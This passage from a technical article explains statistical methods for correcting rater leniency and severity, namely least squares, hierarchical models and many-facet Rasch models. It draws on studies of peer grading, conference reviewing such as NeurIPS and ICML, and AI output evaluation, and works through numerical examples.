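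Escalating outputs based on their first score breaks this assumption. For example, suppose two raters are equally lenient, every output has a true quality of 5, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first rater scores everything, so half the outputs get a 6 and half get a 4, and the team requests a second rating only when the first score is 6.

On the shared outputs, the first rater averages 6 and the second averages 5, so the first looks one point more lenient, however many outputs they share.

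The correction then sets the leniencies at +0.5 and −0.5, which lowers the outputs with a single score from 4 to 3.5 and leaves the average of the outputs with two scores at 5.5. This widens the gap between the two groups from 1.5 points to 2, even though all of these outputs are equally good.

As before, the remedy is to estimate leniency only from outputs that the team chose for double rating without looking at the first scores.

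Raters can also cause the problem by choosing which outputs to rate. In the additive model, "noise" includes a rater's personal reaction to a particular output, such as a taste for its style of humour. If a rater volunteers second ratings only for outputs that suit their taste, their noise on the shared outputs is positive on average, and the least-squares estimate of their leniency is too high.

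### Does the correction improve the scores?

An early test appeared in the journal *Applied Psychological Measurement* in 1991. Houston, Raymond and Svec, in *Adjustments for Rater Effects in Performance Assessment*, simulated eight raters scoring 50 or 100 candidates on a 7-point scale. Leniency had an SD of 0.68 in one condition and 1.37 in the other. They deleted scores at random until each candidate had four raters, and then until each had two. They compared four ways of estimating a candidate's true score:

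- averaging the scores that remained
- ordinary least squares
- weighted least squares, which gives inconsistent raters less influence
- imputation, which predicts each missing score from the other raters' scores and then averages real and predicted scores together

All three corrections were more accurate than plain averaging, especially when leniency varied more or data were scarcer. The corrections were about equally accurate with four raters per candidate, but imputation was the most accurate with two. In the hardest condition, which had two raters per candidate and large differences in leniency, plain averaging had 40% more error than imputation for 50 candidates and 52% more for 100. Weighting made no difference, even though some raters had twice the noise variance of others.

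Imputation probably did best because its predictions are pulled towards the average, which makes the estimates more stable when there is little data. But Houston and colleagues warn that imputation isn't valid if, for example, weaker candidates go more often to one group of raters. Least squares can handle that, but the simulation didn't test this case because the deletions were random. The simulated scores also came from an additive model, which favoured all three corrections.

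MacKay and colleagues ran a larger simulation with 15 assessors and 3,000 items scored on a 100-point scale. Item quality and assessor leniency each had a standard deviation of 15 points. With two assessors per item, plain averages were off by about 10 points. Least squares reduced the error to about 6 points with two or three assessors per item, while plain averaging needed more than six assessors per item to do as well. Asking assessors how confident they were in each score, and weighting the scores accordingly, reduced the error by about another point.

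With 400 or more scores per assessor, leniency was easy to estimate. Their second case, adapted from a university's competition for research funding, had far less data. Eleven assessors scored 43 proposals, two assessors per proposal, so 86 scores had to determine 53 unknowns. The estimated leniencies ranged from −20.7 to +14.6, and least squares would have changed four of the ten winners.

Nobody knows whether the new winners were better. Least squares fitted the scores much more closely than plain averaging, but adding ten unknowns always improves the fit. A Bayesian comparison that penalises extra unknowns slightly favoured plain averaging, but by too little for a firm conclusion. Even after the correction, the uncertainty in a proposal's value was about 8 points, and only the top three proposals were reasonably sure to be in the top ten. MacKay and colleagues concluded that the competition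 needed a better plan for who assessed what.

### If leniency is not a constant

When a rater's leniency varies with output quality, least squares still subtracts the same number from all of that rater's scores. That number is roughly the rater's average leniency on the shared outputs.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, argue that real raters are often much more irregular than simple models of leniency assume. One reviewer's 0.2 may be equivalent to another's 0.1, while the first reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the second's 0.9. Most reviewers score too few items to fit more complicated models, and many researchers have concluded that only each reviewer's ranking of the items is worth keeping.

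Wang and Shah prove that the scores still contain some information that rankings don't. They assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings picks the better item half the time.

Picking the item with the higher score doesn't reliably beat guessing. If qualities lie between 0 and 1 and the second reviewer always adds 1, the item that reviewer scores always wins, regardless of its quality. Wang and Shah show that every fixed rule does no better than a coin flip in some case like this. Averaging over more reviewers doesn't solve the problem when each scores only one item, since one reviewer with a large enough bias can decide the result.

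Their solution is to choose at random, but to favour the higher score more strongly when the gap $g$ is larger. One version picks the higher-scoring item with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{g}{1+g}\right)$$

Suppose the items have qualities of 0.8 and 0.3, and the second reviewer adds 1. If the second reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks the better item 80% of the time. If the second reviewer gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and the rule picks the better item 33% of the time. The average is 57%. It is above 50% whatever the reviewers' scales, because the better item either leads in both assignments or leads in one by more than it trails in the other.

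The advantage can be tiny. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the rule was right about 55% of the time. With two perfectly calibrated reviewers, it was right only a little over 60% of the time, while picking the higher score would always have been right. The proof also depends on random assignment, so this result can't replace shared outputs when the assignment isn't random. If the reviewer who adds 1 always gets the worse item, the rule in the example is right only 33% of the time.

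Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, reply that Wang and Shah plan for the worst case and limit their ranking method to reviewers who each score a pair of items. They propose a compromise in which the analyst chooses how irregular reviewers may be:

$$y_{ij} = f_j(q_i + e_{ij})$$

Here reviewer $j$ forms a noisy impression of the quality and converts it to a score with the function $f_j$. If $f_j$ only adds a constant, this is the additive model. The analyst can also allow straight lines with different slopes, curves that bend one way, or any increasing function, and can choose differently for each reviewer. The method then finds the qualities and functions that explain the scores with the smallest total squared noise. Placing the noise inside the function keeps the calculation manageable even when the analyst allows any increasing function.

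Allowing slopes to differ requires more overlap, because one shared output can determine either a rater's leniency relative to another rater or that rater's slope, but not both. In the three-rater example, if a one-point difference in quality changes A's scores by only half a point, the qualities of outputs 1 and 2 on B's scale become 7 and 9 instead of 6 and 7. All seven scores still fit exactly, but output 2 is now ahead of output 5.

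Tan and colleagues work out exactly how much overlap is enough to recover the qualities when the functions are straight lines and there is no noise. Their test starts with each reviewer as a separate group and merges two groups whenever at least two items have reviews from both, until no more groups can merge. If a single group then covers every item, the scores determine all the qualities, apart from the zero point and unit of the scale. If not, the overlap alone doesn't guarantee this. The three-rater example fails because A and B share only one output, as do B and C. It would pass if A also scored output 4 and C also scored output 3.

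Organisers can run this check before reviewing starts. If two groups remain separate, Tan and colleagues suggest asking a reviewer in one group to review two items from the other. In their simulations, assignments that passed the check were also more robust to noise than random ones.

They then simulated a conference with 1,000 papers and 1,000 reviewers. Each reviewer scored five papers, and the organisers accepted the top 10%. The reviewers' functions were straight lines. The table gives the share of the truly best 100 papers that were accepted under each method.

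| Method | No noise | Noise SD of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40.0% | 39.2% |
| Earlier Bayesian method | 76.2% | 71.5% |
| Earlier least-squares method with slopes | 97.1% | 69.2% |
| New method, any increasing function | 91.7% | 75.9% |
| New method, straight lines | 100% | 80.1% |

Knowing the right type of function mattered less once there was noise. In a noisy simulation that mixed several types of function, the method accepted 71.1% of the best papers when it was given each reviewer's type and 67.7% when it wrongly assumed straight lines.

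The gain over plain averaging is so large partly because the simulated reviewers disagreed so much. Their slopes ranged from 0 to 2, which alone could turn a typical paper's quality of 5.3 into any score from 0 to 10.6. Tan and colleagues didn't test the plain additive correction, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from modelling the slopes.

The gain was much smaller on real data from a computer science course in Hamburg, where students graded each other's homework and the teaching assistants' grades served as the truth. For the first assignment, plain averaging found 80.9% of the best half of the submissions. The new method found 82.2% when limited to straight lines and 78.5% when allowed any increasing function. With about 250 submissions, the 1.3-point improvement amounts to one or two pieces of homework. The ranking of the methods also changed from one assignment to the next.

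## Hierarchical models from peer grading and conference reviewing

Least squares estimates each rater's leniency without using any information about how lenient raters are in general. When raters have scored only a few outputs each, much of the variation among the estimates is noise, so the rater who looks most lenient is probably less lenient than they look.

A *hierarchical model* allows for this. It keeps the additive model but assumes that quality, leniency and noise each come from a normal distribution:

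$$q_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma_q^2), \quad b_j \sim N(0, \sigma_b^2), \quad e_{ij} \sim N(0, \sigma_e^2)$$

The distributions for $q$ and $b$ are called *priors*. We can estimate their variances from the scores. Two raters' scores for the same output both include its quality, so their covariance is $\sigma_q^2$. One rater's scores for two different outputs both include that rater's leniency, so their covariance is $\sigma_b^2$.

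Now suppose rater $j$ scored $n$ shared outputs whose quality we know well because many other people scored them, and that the rater's scores were too high by $d$ on average. Least squares estimates a leniency of $d$. The hierarchical model gives

$$\hat{b}_j = \frac{n}{n + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_b^2}\, d$$

which is closer to zero. With a noise SD of 1 and a leniency SD of 0.5, a rater who scores 1 point too high gets these estimates:

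| Shared outputs | Estimated leniency | Error (SD) | Error of least squares (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | No estimate |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the priors are right, the shrunken estimate never does worse on average than ignoring leniency, whereas a least-squares correction can. The two corrections nearly agree when raters share 100 outputs, so shrinkage matters most when raters have few outputs in common.

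The same estimates come from least squares with two penalties added:

$$\sum_{(i,j)} (y_{ij} - q_i - b_j)^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_q^2}\sum_i (q_i - \mu)^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_b^2}\sum_j b_j^2$$

The last term pulls leniencies towards zero. The middle term pulls qualities towards the overall average, which causes most of the problems described later in this section.

### Peer grading in an online course

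*Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech et al., 2013) applied such models to two runs of a Stanford course on Coursera. About 7,200 students did design tasks for building a website and gave each other 63,199 grades. Each student graded five randomly chosen submissions per assignment. A typical submission received four grades, and its official score was their median.

Each student graded five submissions, one of which came, without the student knowing, from a small set that the course staff had also graded. Each submission in this set received about 160 student grades, so Piech and colleagues used the set as their test. They removed all the grades of one such submission, estimated the graders' leniencies from the remaining data, and then predicted the submission's grade from the grades of four of its graders, drawn at random. They did this 3,000 times per submission. They used the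 average of all the student grades as the true grade, rather than the staff grade, because they thought that ambiguities in the marking guide caused most of the differences between staff and student grades.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Method | What differs between graders | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of four grades | Nothing | 7.95 | 6.43 |
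| PG1-bias | Leniency | 5.42 | 4.84 |
| PG1 | Leniency and amount of noise | 5.40 | 4.81 |
| PG2 | As PG1, but leniency carries over from the previous assignment | 5.40 | 4.75 |
| PG3 | Leniency, and noise that depends on the grader's own grade | 5.30 | 4.73 |

PG3 reduced the error by 33% in the first run and 26% in the second. (The paper reports 31% for the second, which doesn't match its own error figures.) In the second run, the share of grades within 10 points of the truth rose from 88% to 97%.

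Almost all of the gain came with the simplest model, PG1-bias, and Piech and colleagues attribute 95% of it to estimating leniency. That figure is probably too high, because PG1-bias also replaces the median with a kind of average and pulls each grade towards the class mean. If the noise is normal, averaging four grades is already about 8% more accurate than taking their median, and the comparison didn't include a plain average.

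Estimating how noisy each grader is added very little, because a handful of grades says little about a person's variance. In simulated data, it made a notable difference only when students graded more than ten assignments. PG3 avoids the problem by using two numbers for the whole class instead of one per grader:

$$\text{variance of the noise} = \frac{1}{\theta_0 + \theta_1 s_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the grader's own grade on the assignment. If $\theta_1$ is positive, the grades that good students give count for more. PG2 instead uses a grader's leniency on earlier assignments to estimate their leniency on the current one. Students' estimated leniency on one assignment had a correlation of 0.33 with their estimated leniency on the next, so earlier grades improve the estimate, but a grader's leniency is far from fixed.

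The models also estimate how certain each grade is. After all the grades were in, 54% of submissions still had less than a 90% estimated probability that their grade was within 10 points of the true one. An evaluation team could send the outputs with the least certain scores to extra raters, as long as it keeps all the earlier scores in the model.

### A course where plain averages did as well

The Hamburg homework data at the end of the previous section come from Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*. They fitted two models much like PG1, one to each exercise separately and one to the whole semester, in which a typical student gave 57 grades. In simulations, the whole-semester model with four grades per submission was as accurate as a plain average of nine. On the real grades, neither model was more accurate than the plain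 average.

| | Piech and colleagues | Sajjadi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Website design | Algorithms and proofs |
| Grades per submission | 4 | About 6 |
| Simple method | Median | Mean |
| True grade | Average of about 160 students | A teaching assistant's grade |
| Best model's effect on error | −33% and −26% | No improvement |

One difference is how much graders vary in leniency. Sajjadi and colleagues put all grades on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that few students had a bias above 0.1 in either direction, while more than half had a noise SD of at least 0.14. If leniency had an SD of 0.05, which is consistent with these results, knowing every student's leniency exactly would reduce the error of an average grade by only 6%. For a 30% reduction, leniency would have to vary about as much as noise does.

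The choice of which grades to treat as true matters at least as much. Many students missed the same mistakes and gave full marks to wrong solutions that the teaching assistants scored at zero. No model of individual graders can correct an error that most of them share. Such errors didn't count in the Stanford test because it used the students' own consensus as the true grade. A team that checks its leniency correction against the average of the same pool of raters will also miss the errors they share.

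Inconsistency among the teaching assistants doesn't seem to explain the result. Their average grades were similar, and when Sajjadi and colleagues added noise to the true grades in simulations, the models still performed best by a wide margin. Estimating each student's leniency directly from the teaching assistants' grades didn't help either.

Sajjadi and colleagues also noticed that students with better homework marks gave slightly lower grades (a correlation of −0.22). They attribute this to skill, because better students find more flaws. A model that treats these lower grades as severity raises them, which undoes correct deductions. The same could happen to the scores of an expert who catches factual errors in AI answers that other raters miss.

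### What the NeurIPS variances mean

Conference reviewing has used these models for longer than peer grading has. John Platt first wrote one for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (then called NIPS) in 2002 and described it with Chris Burges in 2012, according to Neil Lawrence's blog post *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014). It used least squares and penalised large estimates. The 2013 organisers turned the penalties into normal priors, and the 2014 programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Lawrence, independently arrived at nearly the same model. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, saw the corrected scores next to the raw ones and used both.

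Cortes and Lawrence (2021) later published the variances in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. The data were about 6,000 scores from 1 to 10 that 1,474 reviewers gave to 1,678 papers.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Quality on which a paper's reviewers agree | 1.28 | 45.9% |
| Reviewer's leniency | 0.24 | 8.6% |
| Reviewer's own opinion of the paper | 1.27 | 45.5% |

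The last row is the noise term of the additive model. Much of it may be careful judgement, for example about how much novelty matters, but other reviewers of the same paper don't share that judgement.

Removing leniency therefore leaves most of the disagreement. The difference between two reviewers' scores for the same paper has a variance of $2(0.24 + 1.27) = 3.02$. If we knew every reviewer's leniency exactly and subtracted it, the variance would fall to 2.54, and the typical gap between two reviewers would shrink from 1.74 points to 1.59.

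The real gain is smaller because most reviewers scored only about four papers. With two other reviewers per paper, the quality of each paper is itself uncertain, with a variance of about 0.47. Adding this to the noise in the shrinkage formula gives a weight of

$$\frac{4}{4 + (1.27 + 0.47)/0.24} \approx 0.35$$

A reviewer who scores 1 point higher than expected gets an estimated leniency of 0.35. The correction reduces the variance due to leniency from 0.24 to about 0.15, and the total error in a single review by about 6%.

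In 2014 the chairs also sent 10% of the papers to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees disagreed on 43, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, even after correction for leniency.

Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, which predicts a correlation of 0.50. But that is the correlation between two single reviews. The same variances imply a correlation of about 0.75 between averages of three reviews. The shortfall may arise because a paper's reviewers discuss it and influence each other. The model's estimate of shared quality then includes any resulting agreement, even though a separate committee might not have reached it.

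### What conferences do now

The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks experimented with the Cortes–Lawrence model in 2025. Scarpiniti and Comminiello (2026), in *The IJCNN 2025 Review Process*, describe how the organisers ranked 5,526 papers by both raw and corrected scores. If the two rankings agreed on a paper, the decision followed them. If they disagreed, the organisers carefully read the reviews and the area chair's recommendation. This is a sensible way to use an uncertain correction, because people decide the papers whose outcome depends on it. But reviewers had only 2.41 papers each on average, so if the variances were like those of NeurIPS 2014, the model would attribute only a quarter of a typical reviewer's deviation to leniency.

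NeurIPS now describes calibration as a matter of discussion in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). When reviewers disagreed, the chairs looked for consensus between area chairs and senior area chairs. As a result, some papers with high ratings were rejected and others were accepted against reviewers' advice. The chairs mention no statistical adjustment among the 21,575 submissions. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores just to end a discussion with a paper's authors while staying critical in private, which a constant leniency per reviewer can't capture.

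ICML adopted a different approach as policy in 2026. An author with several submissions ranks them, and an algorithm adjusts the reviewers' scores to fit that order. This helps with comparisons between one author's papers, but not between authors.

Chairs have several reasons not to adjust scores. John Langford found adjustment harmful at ICML 2012, as one would expect when a noisy estimate of leniency rests on a few papers. Shrinkage reduces that risk, but it also reduces the benefit, which the NeurIPS variances suggest was already small. Corrected scores are also harder to explain. Piech and colleagues worried that students would resent grades from a model they couldn't inspect, and Sajjadi and colleagues counted simplicity as an advantage of the plain average. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, also raise the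 objection that people may game a normalized score, though they reply that authors already choose research areas strategically.

### When strict raters get weak work

The hierarchical model draws each rater's leniency and each output's quality independently, so it implicitly treats the outputs in every slice as a random sample from the same distribution. In 2014, however, NeurIPS instructed its reviewers not to assume that they had received "an unbiased sample of papers".

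Because of this assumption, outputs with a single rater affect the estimates of leniency, unlike in least squares. If a rater gives low scores to the outputs no one else rated, the model treats the rater as probably strict, since a random sample of that size would rarely be so weak.

Suppose rater A has a leniency of +0.5 and rater B of −0.5. They share 20 outputs, and each scores another 100 alone. Quality and noise have an SD of 1, and leniency has an SD of 0.5. Let $D_s$ be the gap between their averages on the $k$ shared outputs and $D_o$ the gap on the $n$ outputs that each scored alone. The model's estimate of how much more lenient A is than B is

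$$\frac{\dfrac{k}{\sigma_e^2} D_s + \dfrac{n}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} D_o}{\dfrac{k}{\sigma_e^2} + \dfrac{n}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

The weights here are 20 for the shared outputs, 50 for the others, and 4 for the prior, which pulls the gap towards zero. The true gap is 1.

| Outputs scored alone | $D_o$ | Hierarchical estimate | Least-squares estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
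| Equally good | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| B's are 1 point weaker | 2 | 1.62 | 1 |
| A's are 1 point weaker | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |

These figures are averages over the noise. The least-squares estimate has an SD of 0.32, while the hierarchical model's stated uncertainty is only 0.16. With random assignment, that smaller uncertainty is accurate and the hierarchical model is the better choice. When the strict rater gets the weak work, its estimate is 1.62 ± 0.16, which is off from the true value by almost four times the stated uncertainty. Subtracting this estimate from the raw gap of 2 leaves a difference in quality of 0.38 instead of 1.

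Adding more outputs that only one rater scores makes this worse. If each rater scores 1,000 outputs alone instead of 100, the estimate rises to 1.95, because the unshared outputs outweigh the 20 shared ones.

**Predictors of quality** reduce the problem. Let $x_i$ be something we know about an output before anyone rates it, such as its topic, its source model or an independent automatic score, and replace the prior on quality with

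$$q_i \sim N(\mu + \beta x_i, \sigma_q^2)$$

The model then compares the scores in a rater's slice with the scores we would expect given $x$. If $x$ accounts for 0.8 points of the 1-point difference in quality, the adjustment lowers $D_o$ from 2 to 1.2 and the estimate from 1.62 to 1.08. We can also let a rater's expected leniency depend on the average of $x$ in their slice. This stops $\beta$ from absorbing leniency when, say, strict raters mostly handle the hard topics. Neither term corrects for differences in quality that $x$ doesn't measure.

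*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) provides a case where such a predictor would matter. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues asked authors, reviewers and others to score the quality of reviews on a 7-point scale. Authors' scores were 1.4 points higher for reviews that favoured accepting their paper than for reviews that favoured rejecting it, although the reviews in each pair compared were similar in length and in the scores other people gave them. Goldberg and colleagues then fitted the Cortes–Lawrence model with a separate leniency variance for each kind of evaluator. The leniency variance for authors was 0.78 times the variance of quality, compared with about 0.45 times for everyone else.

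In that model, each author has one constant leniency. An author who scored only favourable reviews will look lenient, and one who scored only unfavourable reviews will look severe, even if both would have scored the same reviews identically. Some of the extra variance among authors may therefore come from the verdicts they happened to receive. Including each review's verdict as a predictor of authors' scores would separate the effect of the verdict from the author's leniency.

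When the assignment isn't random and nobody has good predictors, it is usually safer to drop the prior on quality and keep only the one on leniency. This is the same as making $\sigma_q^2$ infinite, which gives the unshared outputs zero weight. The estimate in the example becomes 0.83 in all three rows, with an uncertainty of 0.29. Shrinkage still makes it a little too small, but the quality of the unshared outputs no longer affects it.

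### Confident numbers for groups with no link

Microsoft's *Calibrating reviews of conference submissions* describes a similar model for the data-mining conference KDD in 2009. It explains that the model can separate reviewers' standards from papers' quality because each paper has several reviewers and each reviewer has several papers. As the earlier component search showed, that isn't enough if the reviewers and papers fall into separate groups. Least squares then has no unique solution, which at least alerts the analyst to the problem. A hierarchical model doesn't give this warning, because its priors determine how the groups compare and so it always has a unique solution.

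Take the raters from the first section, who each scored 100 outputs with none in common and averaged 7 and 5. With the same SDs as before, the data support two very different answers:

| Model | Estimated gap in leniency | Reported uncertainty (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Priors on quality and leniency | 1.85 | 0.19 |
| Prior on leniency only | 0 | 0.71 |

Under the model with both priors, A is almost certainly more lenient, and the uncertainty keeps shrinking as the slices grow. That confidence comes entirely from assuming that the slices were random samples. Without the prior on quality, the model correctly gives an estimated difference in leniency of zero, with uncertainty as wide as it was before any scoring.

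Whole research areas can be almost separate in this way. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that in 2015 a cluster of papers and reviewers, mainly in reinforcement learning, had few links to the rest of the conference. Suppose such a cluster has no outside links, 100 reviewers with four papers each and three reviews per paper, and its scores average half a point above everyone else's. With the variances from 2014, the model attributes 16% of the half point to leniency, 63% to better papers and the rest to noise. This split depends only on the variances and the numbers of reviewers and papers.

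The model attributes so little of the half point to leniency because the prior also treats reviewers as independent, and the average leniency of 100 independent reviewers would rarely be far from zero. But colleagues in one field may share a standard. The whole half point could then be leniency, and the model would leave most of it in the scores. An extra leniency term for each area would allow for this, but the model can estimate its size only from reviewers who work in more than one area.

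We don't know how much research areas differ in leniency. Xu and colleagues studied 50,289 submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference, where the pools of reviewers for different topics only partly overlap. Among 2026 submissions with an average score of about 5.0, acceptance rates for a typical pair of topics differed by 6 percentage points. The data can't show whether area chairs were correcting for strict or lenient fields or knew things about the papers that the scores didn't reflect.

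The fitting procedure produces no warning when links are missing. In their technical appendix, Cortes and Lawrence mention separate groups of reviewers and papers only because they make the calculation faster. Analysts therefore need to run the component search themselves before fitting the model. They can also fit the model with and without the prior on quality. If the gap between two groups changes a lot, as it does for raters A and B, the gap comes from the prior and not from the scores.

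## Many-facet Rasch models for ratings on an ordered scale

The corrections so far add and subtract scores, as if the step from 1 to 2 were as large as the step from 4 to 5. Few rating scales have equal steps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the rules that OpenAI's raters used to score the accuracy of summaries from 1 to 7. A summary with even a small claim that wasn't in the source text could get at most a 5, and one with a substantial unsupported claim got a 4. So a trivial error lowers the highest possible score by two points, and a serious one lowers it by only one more.

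Raters also space the categories differently. In an earlier project, OpenAI asked people to rate a language model's outputs from 1 to 10, then dropped the idea. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), two good labellers would often differ by a "(noisy) monotonic transform", meaning they put outputs in roughly the same order but spread them differently along the scale, and subtracting a constant doesn't fix that.

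When an output is excellent, a lenient rater and a strict one may both give it the highest mark, so their ratings of it won't show that they differ in leniency.

The *many-facet Rasch model* handles unequal steps and the ends of the scale by modelling the probability of each category instead of the score. Linacre published it in 1989, building on Georg Rasch's work. A *facet* is anything that systematically affects the score, such as the output, the rater or the criterion.

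### The model, term by term

Let $P_k$ be the probability that rater $j$ puts output $i$ in category $k$ on criterion $c$. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_i - \delta_c - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

- $\theta_i$ is the output's quality.
- $\delta_c$ is the criterion's difficulty. High scores are rarer on a difficult criterion.
- $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity.
- $\tau_k$ is the *threshold* between category $k-1$ and category $k$. Thresholds can be any distance apart, so the steps needn't be equal.

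The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a category against the one just below it, and its unit is the *logit*. At 0 logits the two categories are equally likely. At 1 logit the higher one is 2.7 times as likely, and at 2 logits it is 7.4 times as likely. The model is still additive, but on the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit.

To get the probabilities of all the categories, write $D$ for $\theta_i - \delta_c - \alpha_j$. On a scale from 1 to 5,

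$$P_k = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{s=2}^{k}(D - \tau_s)\right)}{\sum_{h=1}^{5}\exp\left(\sum_{s=2}^{h}(D - \tau_s)\right)}$$

where the sum for category 1 is zero.

Suppose the four thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and an output has a quality of 2. For a rater with a severity of 1, $D$ is 1. Subtracting each threshold from $D$ gives 4, 2, 0 and −2, so the running totals for the five categories are 0, 4, 6, 6 and 4. Their exponentials are 1, 54.6, 403.4, 403.4 and 54.6, and dividing each by their sum gives the bottom row of this table:

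| Rater's severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 0% | 0% | 6% | 47% | 47% | 4.40 |
| 0 (average) | 0% | 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 3.98 |
| +1 (severe) | 0% | 6% | 44% | 44% | 6% | 3.50 |

The expected score is the sum of the categories, each multiplied by its probability. The output's *fair average* is 3.98, the score we would expect from a rater of average severity on a criterion of average difficulty. This corrected score is on the original scale, so people can interpret it and apply a pass mark.

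The same two raters differ by much less on better outputs:

| Output quality (logits) | Lenient rater | Severe rater | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 |

A team that measured the one-point gap on ordinary outputs and used the additive correction would subtract half a point from the lenient rater's scores and add half a point to the severe rater's. On the best output, this would turn 5.0 and 4.9 into 4.5 and 5.4, so the output would look nearly a point better if the severe rater scored it.

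The Rasch model avoids this mistake, but it can't recover the information lost when ratings reach the top of the scale. If every rater gives an output the top mark on every criterion, the output's estimated quality is infinite, and its ratings can't show which rater is more lenient. When most outputs get top marks, a team will learn more about its raters by adding a harder criterion than by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

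### Estimating severity and fixing the zero point

Linacre's program Facets starts from rough values and calculates the expected total score for each rater, output and criterion. If a rater's actual total is lower than expected, the program raises the rater's severity. It repeats this process for every facet until the actual and expected totals match. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* notes that totals are enough because they are *sufficient statistics*, meaning that once we know who scored what, an output's total contains all the information the ratings contain about its quality.

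Like least squares, this procedure assumes nothing about how quality is distributed, so it can handle non-random assignment as long as shared outputs link the raters. Other programs use *marginal maximum likelihood*, which assumes a distribution for quality, usually a normal one. This distribution acts as a prior on quality, as in the hierarchical models, and causes the same errors when strict raters get weak outputs.

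As in the additive model, the analyst has to fix the zero point. Analysts usually make the rater severities, the criteria and the thresholds each average zero, without constraining the outputs. A severity of zero then means "as strict as the average rater in this pool". If the whole pool is too generous, the fair averages will be too high.

*Anchoring* replaces that convention with outside knowledge. The analyst fixes some values, such as the quality of outputs that experts have already scored, and estimates the rest given those. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this with a hate-speech scale that 11,143 people had helped to calibrate. They fixed the comments' scores and the difficulty of each question at the values from that human calibration, so the severities of nine AI raters were measured relative to people rather than to each other.

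Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) shows how fair averages can differ from raw averages. Eighteen trained raters marked essays in an exam of German as a foreign language. Raters 14 and 10 gave almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48, but the model estimated that their severity differed by 2.85 logits. Rater 14 was severe but had marked stronger candidates than rater 10, who was lenient. Rater 14's fair average was 3.15 and rater 10's was 3.94.

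One candidate happened to get the two harshest raters. The candidate's marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair average was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Using fair averages would have moved 53 candidates (17.3%) by one level, 41 of them down. The exam had no independent record of the candidates' true levels, so these changes are not proven improvements.

### What the fit statistics can and cannot detect

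Once the model has its estimates, it gives an expected score $e$ and a variance $w$ for every rating $x$. The *standardized residual* is

$$z = \frac{x - e}{\sqrt{w}}$$

and two averages of its square describe each rater:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum z^2 \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum w z^2}{\sum w}$$

A rater's infit and outfit mean squares should both be close to 1. Values above 1 mean the rater is less predictable than the model expects, and values below 1 mean the rater is more predictable than it expects. Analysts commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, though some prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

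A single unexpected rating can raise outfit sharply. Suppose the lenient rater from the example gives 19 unremarkable scores to outputs of quality 2, then gives a 3 to an output of quality 6. The expected score for that output is 4.98 with very little variance, so the squared standardized residual is about 220. Outfit rises to 12, while infit, which gives less weight to ratings with little variance, rises only to 1.5. The analyst should check that rating before concluding anything about the rater.

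Low values can come from central tendency, halo, or raters copying each other. Eckes warns that two insecure raters who mark the same essays may consult each other to be safe.

Fit statistics don't detect constant severity, because the Rasch model has already adjusted for it. A rater who is three logits too harsh on everything can have a perfect infit of 1. Fit statistics also miss errors that all the raters share, since the expected scores come from the same ratings. If a rater is harsh only towards one AI model and scores only that model's outputs, the harshness looks like ordinary severity.

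Good overall fit can also hide problems with particular criteria. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one Rasch model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and another to ratings by 17 small open-weight language models. In both, the standardized residuals had a mean near 0 and an SD near 1, as they should. But the two panels' estimates of summary quality correlated at only 0.37. The panels also differed in which ratings fitted badly. On consistency with the source article, 75% of the AI panel's residuals were larger than that panel's median, while 51% of the human panel's were larger than its own median.

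When Cong and colleagues kept only the three human experts and the seven larger models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69. Nothing in either panel's overall residuals had indicated that the choice of raters mattered so much.

### A closer look at the OpenAI summaries

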